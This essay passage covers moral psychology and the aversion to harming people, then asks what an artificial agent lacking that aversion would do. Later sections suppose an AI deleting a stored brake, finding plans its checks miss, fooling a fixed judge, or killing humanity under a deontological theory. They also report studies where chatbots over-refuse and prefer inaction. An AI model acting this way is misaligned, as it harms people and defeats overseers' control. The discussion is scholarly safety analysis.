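Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues that the aversion responds to a morally irrelevant feature of harmful acts. For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone. Singer thinks they evolved quick emotional reactions to that sort of violence. Killing someone by throwing a switch has been possible for only a century or two, too short a time for a similar reaction to evolve. Singer argues that how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference. He concludes that there is very probably no morally relevant difference between the footbridge and switch cases, so philosophers should stop looking for a principle that justifies treating them differently.

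Many philosophers use a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust a moral theory and their considered judgments until the two agree. Utilitarianism does badly by this method because it sometimes recommends things that most people find appalling, such as framing an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others. Singer also argues that if people are appalled only because their ancestors lived in small groups, a theory is no worse for conflicting with their judgment.

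The evolutionary part of this argument now looks weak. Greene (2017), who once suggested that the aversion was inborn, says in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that he has become increasingly convinced that people mostly learn it. He adds that this may not do much to vindicate the aversion. That seems right, because a woman who learned as a child to recoil from shoving people is still reacting to the shove, just as if she had inherited the reaction.

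Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, makes a different argument, about unfamiliar problems. In a 2013 talk with the same title, he compared gut reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning to its manual mode, which takes more effort but can handle new situations. Good judgment requires both. A gut reaction can be reliable only if genes, culture or personal experience have prepared people for the problem. When none of these has, Greene thinks people should rely more on reasoning. Because dual-process theory links reasoning with utilitarian responses, he thinks the argument favors some forms of consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results.

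Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticizes Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, which is hard to apply because whether a problem is familiar depends on how it is described. Almost nobody has stopped a trolley with a stranger's body, so the footbridge case is unfamiliar when described that way. But it can also be described as shoving someone, which everyone has seen, or as hurting one person for the good of the rest, which most people have heard someone defend.

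### Whether the science matters to the argument

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) replies to Singer and to Greene's earlier papers. He begins by rejecting three arguments that he thinks readers will be tempted to find in their work.

- *Emotion produces the refusal to push, so the refusal counts for nothing.* This assumes that emotions are worse guides than reasoning, but many philosophers have thought that emotions help people see what matters.
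- *Emotional reactions are rough shortcuts, so they are unreliable.* Psychologists can show that a shortcut in probability is unreliable because they know the right answers. Nobody has an agreed list of right answers in ethics.
- *The refusal evolved for an environment that no longer exists.* Evolution presumably also gave people the idea that five deaths are worse than one, along with their ability to do mathematics.

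Singer anticipated the last reply. He says the judgment about five deaths is a rational intuition and doesn't seem to come from our evolutionary past, because evolution gave people no general love of strangers. Berker finds this hard to believe. A parent who could save either one child or five would leave more descendants by saving the five, so evolution could easily have favored counting lives, though it wouldn't have favored counting strangers equally. Harel similarly objects in *On the Irrelevance of Neuroscience to Moral Theory* that consequentialist theories have to use intuitions too.

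Berker thinks Singer and Greene's best argument is that people refuse to push because the harm is up close and personal, but this has no moral importance, so their refusals give us no reason to think pushing is wrong. His main objection is that the claim about moral importance comes from moral reflection, which anyone can do without experiments, and that once we accept it, the brain scans add nothing to the argument. The argument would be just as good if the refusals had nothing to do with emotion.

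He also doubts that closeness explains the refusals. In a case invented by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the tray around, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, even though it takes a hard push. Even if people refuse because of something irrelevant, those who give utilitarian responses may be ignoring something relevant, such as the fact that the six are separate people, so a gain for five doesn't compensate the one who dies.

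Greene replied in 2010 with *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, which he circulated as a work in progress. He agrees that no scientific finding can establish a moral conclusion without a moral premise, but argues that a finding can still help establish one. Suppose researchers discover that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death penalty cases. To conclude that some of those decisions are unfair, we also need the premise that race ought not to matter. Almost everyone already accepts that premise, but they learn of the unfairness from the research. Greene thinks the footbridge case is similar. People approve less of pushing the man off the footbridge than of dropping him through a trapdoor, yet hardly anyone believes that pushing matters in itself, so Greene concludes that their judgments are at least somewhat unreliable.

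Greene has the stronger argument on psychology. Berker accepts that killing with bare hands is no worse than killing from a distance, so their remaining disagreement is about what causes the refusals, which experiments can investigate. But Greene concedes most of Berker's point about neuroscience. He says his argument doesn't depend on the brain data, because other kinds of evidence could support dual-process theory just as well.

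But his own example also shows that finding an inconsistency doesn't tell us which judgment to change. If juries send black defendants to death row more often than white defendants who committed the same crimes, the juries are being unfair, but that alone doesn't tell us whether they should send more white defendants there or fewer black ones. Similarly, someone who learns that she approves of the trapdoor but not the push could become consistent by approving of both or condemning both.

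Greene relies on dual-process theory to argue that they should approve of both. He says that reasoning is less likely to be misled by a detail such as a push. But researchers have had difficulty confirming in experiments that reasoning leads to utilitarian responses. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, note that many cognitive scientists have rejected the theory on empirical grounds.

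Berker also notes in a footnote that Greene uses patients with vmPFC damage as evidence for his theory and then urges people to disregard the feelings that these patients lack. Yet many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives. This is a fair reason not to want to be like them, but they have lost much more than an aversion to harming people.

### A feeling as evidence

Something can be morally unimportant and still be a good warning. Gas companies add a smell to natural gas so that people notice leaks. The smell is harmless, but ignoring it for that reason would be a serious mistake. Shoving a person may matter just as little in itself, but people who feel like shoving someone are usually about to hurt him for no good reason.

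The philosopher Peter Railton defended moral intuitions roughly along these lines in 2014. As Greene describes his view, feelings come from learning systems that combine a great deal of experience, much of it hard to put into words. Railton imagines a defense attorney in a murder trial who has very strong evidence but senses that she isn't getting through to the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. At first she couldn't have explained why she needed to change her approach, but years in court had taught her to notice that something was wrong.

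Railton applies the same idea to a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt used to show that people condemn things without good reasons. A brother and sister decide to have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, and it does them no harm. Most people insist that this was wrong even after running out of arguments. Railton replies that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, which can be reckless even if no harm results, and that people may have sensed the danger without being able to explain it.

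Greene accepts most of this and says that he and Railton differ mainly in emphasis. But he thinks learning produces good intuitions only if people have experience of the right kinds of cases and the rewards and punishments they learn from reflect the values they actually hold. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but it won't prepare her for ice fishing in Manitoba. And if her instructor doesn't know which fish are worth catching, she will learn to catch the wrong ones.

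By this standard, most people are well trained in the ordinary effects of shoving but have almost no experience of shoving that saves five lives. The unusual dilemmas reverse the ordinary connection between violence and harm, so Greene thinks the aversion is a good guide to ordinary violence but not to these cases. That makes it a poor test of moral theories, which is his main concern. This flaw matters less to someone on a real bridge, who can't be sure she is in one of the unusual cases even if she seems to be.

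### When refusing to kill saves more lives

R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian philosopher, built this uncertainty into his theory, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In daily life, people should follow firm, fairly simple principles, such as not killing, and should find it very hard to break them. When they are calm and have time and information, they can think critically about which principles would lead to the best results if people absorbed them. They shouldn't try to recalculate in the middle of a crisis, because they will probably misjudge the facts and are apt to persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the best. The lifeboat captain who killed the cabin boy, for example, stood to benefit from the killing because he was one of those who ate the body.

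An example with invented figures shows how much these mistakes matter. An agent faces 10,000 situations in which killing someone might conceivably help. In ten of them, one death would prevent five. The agent recognizes all ten and acts, saving 50 people and killing ten, for a net gain of 40 lives. But he also sometimes mistakes one of the other 9,990 situations for such a case, and then he kills someone without saving anyone.

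| How often he is fooled in the other 9,990 situations | Killed for nothing | Net lives saved in the ten real cases | Overall result of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 40 | About 60 lives lost |
| 0.4% | About 40 | 40 | About even |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 40 | About 30 lives saved |

An aversion strong enough to veto every killing would score zero in each row. That is about 60 lives better than acting if the agent is fooled 1% of the time, and about 30 lives worse if he is fooled 0.1% of the time. Even though an agent fooled 1% of the time gets 99% of the ordinary situations right, he would be wrong in about 100 of the 110 cases in which he decided to kill.

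If p is the chance that killing one person really would save five, then killing saves a net four lives with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p. It saves lives on average only if p is more than one in five. At an error rate of 1%, p is about 9%, and at 0.1% it is about 50%.

The example makes several assumptions, and changing them moves the result in both directions.

- Real cases may be much rarer than one in a thousand. If there were only one in 10,000, the agent could afford to be fooled only about 0.04% of the time.
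- He may miss some of the real cases, which would also make acting less worthwhile.
- A killing may do harm beyond the death itself, by provoking revenge or making people afraid of each other. The example counts only lives.
- More people may be at stake. If one death would save n people, the case only has to have better than a 1 in n chance of being real.

The last of these favors acting but is also dangerous. If someone thinks that one killing will save a million people, he needs only slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of being right for the expected number of lives saved to exceed the one lost. Many organizers of massacres were convinced that they were saving the future. The larger the supposed benefit, the more carefully an agent has to examine how he came to believe in it.

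The error rate will also vary from person to person. People with more psychopathic traits are readier to accept harm that does no good, so they would presumably make more such mistakes. A veto would therefore be most useful in these people, but they seem the least likely to have one. At the other extreme, a surgeon has to overcome any reluctance to cut people open, but her training, her colleagues and the patient's consent keep mistakes fairly rare, so a veto on cutting would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

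The aversion could make the agent stop and check rather than stop him from acting altogether. Suppose checking reduces his error rate from 1% to 0.1% but causes him to miss two of the ten real cases. He then gains 32 lives and loses about ten, which is better than either killing freely or never killing. This may be the best argument for keeping the aversion, but it assumes that discomfort makes people examine the situation more carefully, when it might also make them avoid thinking about it.

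Suppose 1,000 officials each have to decide whether to kill a different prisoner, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the killing will save lives. If their mistakes are independent, about ten prisoners will die, and hardly ever more than 20. If all the officials rely on the same intelligence report, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten deaths in both cases, but a country is much less likely to recover from 1,000 deaths than from ten.

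Shared mistakes also make second opinions useless. If three officials must all approve each killing, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly approving it, independent errors would lead them to approve a mistaken one about once in a million times. If all three have read the same false report, they would still approve it once in a hundred. When any one person can act alone, shared mistakes instead make a wrongful killing less likely. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to push the same man, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will do it, but if they share their mistakes the chance is only 1%. A common aversion to killing helps in all these situations because it doesn't depend on anyone having accurate information.

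A utilitarian can be glad that people have the aversion without treating it as evidence against utilitarianism. Singer believes that pushing the man is right, but he says we may not want to praise people who are capable of it, because they might also push someone when it saves nobody. Caviola and Greene call the aversion generally good because violence is almost always bad for the victim and often bad for the attacker too, and they describe rules against harm as essential guardrails in the real world.

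### Costs in ordinary life

A reluctance to cause harm can affect common decisions as well as rare ones like whether to push a man off a bridge. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from acting. Caviola and Greene describe a tennis player who recommends poisonous food to his opponent, and another who says nothing while his opponent eats it. Both players want the same outcome, but people think the first is worse.

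In a more serious case, some parents hesitate to vaccinate a child because they expect to feel worse if the vaccine harms the child than if the disease does, according to Caviola and Greene. Suppose a disease kills ten in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine prevents the disease completely but kills five in 10,000. These figures are invented and make vaccination look much more dangerous than it usually is. A mother who refuses this vaccine to avoid causing her child's death doubles the child's risk of dying.

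The mother's choice not to vaccinate is harder to defend than a refusal to push the man off the footbridge. The man can object to being used to save other people, but the child who might die from the vaccine is the same child who might die from the disease. Still, it isn't clear that an aversion to violence explains her choice. Giving an injection isn't a violent act, and she may be more afraid of blaming herself afterwards, or may prefer not to intervene.

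People's feelings also discourage them from choosing whom to help. Caviola and Greene report that many people find it cold or unfair to let two people die in order to save three others, and prefer to split their donations among several causes even if that helps fewer people. The unpleasant part of these cases is deciding that someone will go without help, since nobody has to be attacked.

The aversion does little to prevent harms that don't feel like harms. It is weak when someone causes harm by signing an order or pressing a button, and people's feelings respond poorly to numbers. Saving 1,000 lives doesn't feel a hundred times better than saving ten, and one identifiable victim can move people more than 100 statistical ones. An official who approves a cheaper safety standard, knowing that it will kill about 100 people over the next decade, will probably feel less distress than if he had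 pushed one of them off a bridge.

Hare's reasons for restraint apply to this official at least as much as to the man on the bridge, because the official's decision affects more lives and he can easily tell himself that the savings are worth it. But approving a safety standard is unlikely to make him feel sick, so his restraint would have to come from a rule or from colleagues who make him justify the deaths.

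## What an artificial agent without the aversion would keep and lose

An artificial agent with no feelings could decide to push someone off a bridge with no more distress than an official feels when approving a cheaper safety standard. Whether this would make it more dangerous than a person depends on how much of people's restraint comes from their moral principles, which a machine could also have.

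In *Which consequentialism?* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton suspected that much of it comes from elsewhere. They were responding to researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines behave morally, who had suggested building artificial agents around utilitarianism or another consequentialist theory. One problem with this suggestion is that consequentialists disagree about a lot. Some want to maximize pleasure and others the satisfaction of preferences, and either group may disagree about whether to add up everyone's welfare or average it.

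These disagreements hardly show in everyday life. Painlessly killing everyone who is less happy than average would raise average happiness if it didn't make anyone else less happy, but philosophers who want to maximize the average don't seem more likely to commit murder than those who want to maximize the total. Shulman and colleagues think it would be a mistake to infer that a machine could safely have either theory, because the philosophers' good behavior may have little to do with their theories. Moral decisions seem to come mostly from unconscious intuitions, and the reasons people give are often afterthoughts. A human utilitarian also has an aversion to violence and lifelong habits that she has never written down, so a machine that had only her theory might act on conclusions that she never would.

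Writing down the missing intuitions would be difficult. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009) points out that people can't observe what causes their moral intuitions. Most people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge probably wouldn't mention that the push takes muscle power, although this makes a large difference to their answers.

Shulman and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. A situation-action machine follows rules for particular circumstances, while a choice machine puts a value on each outcome and picks the action with the best expected result. This is close to the distinction between stored values and forecasts. They think that very capable agents will have to be more like choice machines, since fixed rules work badly in new situations, and that these agents' values will have to reflect humanity's fully. An agent with such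 values wouldn't need a brake, but the brake matters because its designers may get the values slightly wrong.

*Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* defends the opposite view, that consequentialism is a good foundation for machine ethics, but adds that its argument isn't necessarily practical advice for people. If Shulman and colleagues are right, that caution should apply to machines rather than people. People can hold a dangerous theory fairly safely because their inhibitions will usually stop them from following it too far.

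### What could still stop a harmful act

Suppose a hospital puts an artificial agent in charge of treatment. The agent calculates that killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs would save five patients, and the thought of killing him doesn't bother it. Several other things might still stop it.

An agent without the aversion would probably know that killing visitors is illegal and that nearly everyone would condemn it. This knowledge matters only if it affects what the agent chooses, and patients with vmPFC damage often break social rules they know well. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, therefore includes guidance in his definition of a morally aligned AI. The system must be able to apply moral rules to almost anything it might do, and those rules must largely determine its behavior. An agent that gave morality a weight of 0.2 and efficient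 resource use a weight of 0.8 wouldn't qualify, however well it understood ethics.

An agent without the aversion might still reject a killing that would save a net four lives if it predicted that the news would frighten sick people away from hospitals and lead to more than four additional deaths. But forecasting prevents harm only by changing the calculation, so it gives the agent no reason to hold back from a killing that still has the best overall outcome. Forecasting fails most clearly as a safeguard when nobody would find out, and a good forecaster would also be good at keeping the killing secret.

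A goal of promoting everyone's welfare would rule out killing the visitor to save on heating bills. Such a goal is a large part of what a callous person lacks. In the transplant case, though, the same goal would favor the killing.

The goal is also hard to specify. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine whose only objective is to satisfy people's preferences about their future. The machine would infer these preferences from people's behavior. Some people want others to suffer, so Russell suggests that the machine ignore those preferences. Arvan asks how it would recognize them. If it looked for behavior that makes other people scream or weep, it might free all prisoners and stop parents from sending misbehaving children to their rooms. A machine that tried instead to minimize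 total suffering might enslave everyone if that turned out to involve less suffering overall.

These definitions are crude, and a capable machine might well understand that nobody meant them. But it could understand what people meant without wanting to do it, just as it could know norms without wanting to follow them.

An explicit prohibition on killing would stop the transplant even though the agent calculates that it would be best. But as D'Alessandro points out, nearly everything an agent could do has some chance of seriously harming someone, so a ban on any such chance would leave it unable to act. The hospital would have to stop performing surgery. The agent's designers could instead permit any act with less than, say, a 1% chance of killing someone. But if the agent performs 100 operations that each carry a 0.9% risk, there is about a 60% chance that at least one patient will die. Whether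 the ban permits these operations depends on whether the agent considers them one at a time or all together.

A simple ban also gives the agent no reason to choose one prohibited act over another, even when one is far worse. In D'Alessandro's example, an agent has to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, and it should choose the thousand deaths.

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan finds a similar problem with the wording of moral rules. He argues that existing approaches lead machines to interpret moral requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. A hospital agent that defined killing strictly might refuse to switch off a dying patient's ventilator, while one that defined it flexibly might classify taking a visitor's organs as "reallocation" rather than killing.

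Caution might also stop the agent. If it kept good records of its mistakes, it might conclude that its calculation was too likely to be wrong to justify killing anyone. This takes no feeling, and a machine could be better at it than a person who has convinced himself that killing is justified.

The agent could be uncertain about its values as well as the facts. D'Alessandro says that our confidence in an AI's morality depends on four conditions: we picked the right rules, we trained the system to have them, it applies them correctly, and it comes close when it can't apply them directly. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. An agent that accepted this about itself would have a good reason to ask someone before killing the visitor.

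But caution fails when the agent is confident and mistaken, and it gets weaker as the supposed benefit grows.

### When the rules themselves are the danger

Prohibitions stop an agent from doing some good, and D'Alessandro argues that they can also lead it to do enormous harm.

Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. This is why most of them think it wrong to kill one person to save another, though it may be permissible to kill one to save a million. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing the pain counts as harming the child, having children is permissible only when the pleasures are vastly greater than the pains, and in most lives they may not be. Some philosophers conclude that people shouldn't have children.

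A related argument, which D'Alessandro takes from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, implies that deontologists should avoid almost every kind of action. Driving to work slightly changes the traffic, which changes when some couples conceive and so which children they have. The driver helps to cause everything those children will suffer, whereas by staying in bed he would only have allowed other people to suffer. He should therefore stay in bed, according to the deontologist's principles. Mogensen and MacAskill don't endorse this conclusion. They want deontologists either to revise their principles or to take the distant future more seriously.

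An AI that reached these conclusions might just refuse to help anyone have children, or switch itself off. It would be more dangerous if it expected people to use it, or a later version of it, to create huge numbers of new beings, perhaps by settling other planets. If it thought it should minimize the number of wrongs it would ever commit, it might kill the roughly 10 billion people alive now to avoid helping to create 10²³ later.

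This depends on several disputed steps. A prohibition that applied to each act as it came up would forbid killing those 10 billion people, whatever wrongs the agent expected to commit later. But D'Alessandro only needs to show that a standard and respectable moral theory could lead an agent to kill them, and several philosophers think that people should commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing larger ones later.

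D'Alessandro also explains why the people who hold these theories aren't dangerous. Someone who learned that her favorite theory condoned a serious risk of extinction would take this as strong evidence against it. Common sense, uncertainty, risk aversion and social pressure would stop her from acting on it, and we can't rely on an AI to have these. Shulman and colleagues said much the same about consequentialism, so replacing one theory with the other doesn't solve the problem. D'Alessandro doesn't list an aversion to violence, and only some of the things he does list seem to require feeling.

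### A stored value with nothing felt

A program trained by reinforcement learning can store a negative value for an act and add it to the forecast value of the act's consequences, as people supposedly do in the footbridge dilemma. The hospital agent would then be less likely to kill the visitor, even though it would feel nothing.

This kind of brake avoids some of the problems with prohibitions because it can discourage killing without forbidding every operation that carries a small risk, and it can rank one bad option below another. But it also has weaknesses, some of which would be worse in a machine than in a person.

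- The agent has to acquire the value somehow. Children learn from making each other cry, but nobody can let a machine learn by killing people. It would have to learn from descriptions or simulations, and might not connect these with a real visitor.
- Experience can erase the value. In the earlier example, ten bad experiences gave pushing a value of −0.89. If the same learning rule then rewarded the act as strongly as it had punished it before, three rewards would make the value slightly positive.
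- The agent can find a way around it. People react less strongly to pulling a trigger with a string than to pulling it with a finger, but few of them go looking for string. A machine that compares thousands of plans would tend to pick whichever one its stored values had failed to cover.
- The agent may be able to remove it. If its goal is to save as many lives as possible and a stored value keeps getting in the way, it has a reason to delete that value. A person can't get rid of an aversion just by deciding to.

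Shulman and colleagues raise a more general form of the last problem. They say that an agent that can alter itself must have goals it doesn't want to rewrite. So a brake would last only if the agent agreed it was worth having. It might agree for Hare's reasons, if it accepted that its calculations were often wrong.

An artificial agent might not endorse an aversion to causing harm, and people aren't sure they endorse their own. Open Philanthropy (2016), in notes on a conversation with Shulman, records his view that many moral intuitions seem to come from simple model-free learning, and that we might or might not endorse them on reflection. Some philosophers already reject one of these intuitions, the aversion to pushing someone, and want to disregard it.

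### Psychopathic robots and artificial empathy

Some writers think nothing can substitute for feeling. In *Moral appearances* (2010), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considers the worry that a robot without emotions could at most follow rules, and would be dangerous in the way a psychopath is. He suggests that robots might learn to appear to have emotions, and that this would be less of a problem than it sounds because people also rely on appearances when they judge each other. This may be enough for people to accept a robot, but imitating remorse well wouldn't protect the hospital visitor.

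In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues object that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognizing and displaying emotions. A machine that can do both but isn't affected by anyone's suffering has the skills of a manipulator. They propose making machines vulnerable, so that things can go well or badly for them, and building empathy on that vulnerability.

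Research on people gives some reason to doubt that empathy would work as a brake. Empathy is mainly a response to suffering, and distress at suffering can favor either choice in a sacrificial dilemma. An agent that felt for all six people in the hospital might be more eager to take the visitor's organs to save the other five. Empathy would help far more against indifference or cruelty, which may be the more common danger.

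Making an agent vulnerable would also create problems, because an agent that can be harmed has a reason to protect itself, and people may have obligations to it. Arvan argues that machines with a human-like moral psychology would probably repeat human moral failures and might also be conscious beings entitled to rights and freedoms like ours. He doesn't think the alternatives are safe either, since he expects machines that follow moral rules without a human-like understanding of them to behave inhumanely.

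The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be ruthless by default unless someone makes a technical breakthrough. By his rough estimate, more people who worry about AI disagree with him on this than agree. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he traces much of people's decency to an inborn drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to feel that others approve of us. Because nearly everyone has this drive, we find it strange to exploit a person as coldly as we would use a car engine. Byrnes thinks a mind without such drives would see this as the obvious thing to do.

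In the comments under *6 reasons*, he says sociopaths are the way they are basically because their Approval Reward and sympathy are weak. He suspects that their desire to dominate comes from a separate drive. If so, a machine could lack all three, in which case it would not want to dominate anyone but would still treat people as equipment if that helped it reach its goal.

Approval Reward is closer to the concern for reputation that could explain some refusals to push than to an aversion to violent acts. It has the same limits as that concern, because an agent that wanted approval could get it by hiding what it had done, or by pleasing only the people whose opinion it cared about. Byrnes says he didn't mean to suggest that giving an AI this drive would definitely work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he explores how to use something like human social instincts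 in an AI, and warns that his ideas need a lot more scrutiny.

The most obvious objection is that large language models learn from so much human writing that they may pick up human restraint without human drives. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one commenter thinks it more than 50% likely that learning from human writing, along with training in good character, will produce AIs that pursue goals capably but have the principles to avoid dangerous acts.

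Byrnes replies by imagining a sealed box in which AIs spend the equivalent of thousands of years inventing new sciences. They would have to keep changing themselves, and he thinks the only way to select which changes to keep would be by whether they helped achieve some objective. After enough centuries, what the AIs had learned from people would be a tiny part of what guided them. A fixed judge that rewarded good behavior wouldn't help much, because a strong enough learner would find ways to fool it.

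Another commenter objects that people invented all of our sciences without becoming ruthless, so an AI that imitated people well enough might do the same. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate someone as she was before or after a month of studying mathematics, but not how she changed during it. He doubts that they could do the work in the box, so his argument is mainly about some other kind of AI. Nobody has built the system they are arguing about, which Byrnes says makes the argument hard to settle.

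The comparison with psychopaths is also only partly right. People with strong psychopathic traits know the norms and are less moved by them, as a machine might be, but they also want things for themselves, whereas a machine may have no interest in money or revenge. The comparison with people who suffered vmPFC damage in childhood is more worrying, because a machine would also have to learn the rules without ever having had the feelings. But it would learn them so differently that the comparison is a reason to test machines carefully rather than a prediction of what they will do.

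### Weapons that choose their own targets

The same dispute arises over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that such machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, or out of anger over a friend's death. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it could hold fire until it was surer that its target was a fighter. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

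Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic countered in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that emotions also restrain soldiers, who may spare someone out of compassion. A dictator who orders his troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but he wouldn't have that worry with robots.

Both sides could be right, because removing anger and fear could save civilians while removing compassion and reluctance could endanger them. The evidence isn't good enough to say which effect would be larger. Arkin relied on what soldiers were willing to admit in a survey, and the most famous evidence for a reluctance to kill is S. L. A. Marshall's very doubtful figure about soldiers who didn't fire. A general reluctance to shoot would also save enemy fighters, whom soldiers may lawfully kill, so it isn't the same as respect for the law.

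Human Rights Watch has the better argument when the order itself is criminal, because each soldier decides separately and some may refuse. Robots running the same software will probably all do the same thing, and they will also make the same unintentional mistakes.

Besides leaving out the emotions, Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", which checks each attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. Like other explicit prohibitions, this one is hard to apply to risk. The law lets an attack kill civilians as a side effect if the expected harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage, so applying it would require a judgment much like the one in a sacrificial dilemma.

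He and a colleague also designed a substitute for guilt, a number that rises when an attack does more harm than the robot had predicted. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of more and more of its weapons. This restrains the robot even though it feels nothing, but unlike a person's aversion, the restraint begins only after someone has been hurt.

The two sides have since moved somewhat closer on policy. In 2019 Arkin joined a group of researchers that included Russell, a prominent opponent of these weapons, in proposing a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch still wants a treaty. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it argues that a machine can't understand the value of a human life, so letting one decide to kill violates human dignity. This objection would remain even if Arkin were right that robots would kill fewer civilians.

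People can still restrain a robot, but they may be more forgiving of it than of a soldier. Scheutz and Malle describe earlier research in which about 70% of people approved of sacrificing one person as a side effect of saving four, and found the sacrifice more acceptable when a robot chose it than when a human did. The commander who sends the robot presumably has the ordinary human aversion to causing harm, but giving the order doesn't resemble violence, so the aversion may not restrain him much either.

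## How language models respond to the same dilemmas

People who hope that machines will learn restraint from human writing can point to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Some of those people describe how horrible it would be to push a man off a bridge. To predict what they will write next, a model has to reproduce the pattern of their aversion, which it can do whether or not it feels anything.

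*A moral Turing test* reports that even two fairly primitive models, from the GPT-3.5 generation, endorsed impersonal harms more readily than personal ones, as people do, when researchers gave them scenarios from Greene's group. This difference is part of the evidence that people have an aversion to causing harm, but in a model it may only reflect its training text, which probably includes the trolley problem and decades of argument about it.

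Companies also train their chatbots further by rewarding answers that seem helpful and harmless. A model that won't endorse the push may therefore be copying human reluctance, following this later training or reacting to a quirk in the question's wording. The source of the restraint matters because this training might discourage very different acts from the ones that upset people.

### A preference for doing nothing

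Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tried to find the source of language models' moral biases in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, they gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The dilemmas were fairly realistic, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work.

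The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, endorsing doing nothing more often even when acting would have helped more people. The bias appeared whether or not the action would break a moral rule, which an aversion to causing harm wouldn't explain. In the CNI model's terms, the answers look more like a general preference for inaction (a high I) than sensitivity to norms (a high N).

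The researchers also asked about sacrificing one's own interests to help others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose it about half the time when it meant acting and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A commitment to everyone's welfare shouldn't depend on whether helping someone means quitting a job or staying in it, so the second result alone would overstate the models' altruism.

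Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. In a study that used everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points when the question was reversed. The difference for the models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, another was also trained as a chatbot, and a third, Centaur, was tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no". If these biases came from human writing, the version trained only to predict text should have shown them too.

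This weakens the hope that models will learn human restraint from human writing, at least in this case. Chatbot training did produce restraint, but it discouraged helpful acts as well as harmful ones. The evidence comes from a single family of models, though, and a model without chatbot training may answer so erratically that a modest bias is hard to see. Newer models have also replaced all four that the researchers compared with people.

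### How much depends on the wording

A bias toward "no" makes it hard to tell whether a model accepts a sacrifice. Suppose a model says yes 20% of the time when asked whether it approves of pushing the man, and 30% of the time when asked whether it opposes pushing him. It seems to reject the push 80% of the time on the first question but accept it 70% of the time on the second.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the model's position from the effect of the wording by combining the two answers:

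stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull of the wording = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance that the model favors the sacrifice when "yes" means favoring it, and p₂ is the chance when "no" means favoring it. The stance and the pull can each range from −1 to +1. In the example, p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.7. The stance is therefore −0.1, slightly against pushing, and the pull is −0.5, a strong lean toward "no".

Huang applied this method to ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million questions. The largest pull was −0.91, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it answered without reasoning first. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from where the options appeared. Some of the answers in this condition were unusable, but the wording mattered far more than the dilemma. When the same model reasoned before answering, the pull shrank by 0.70.

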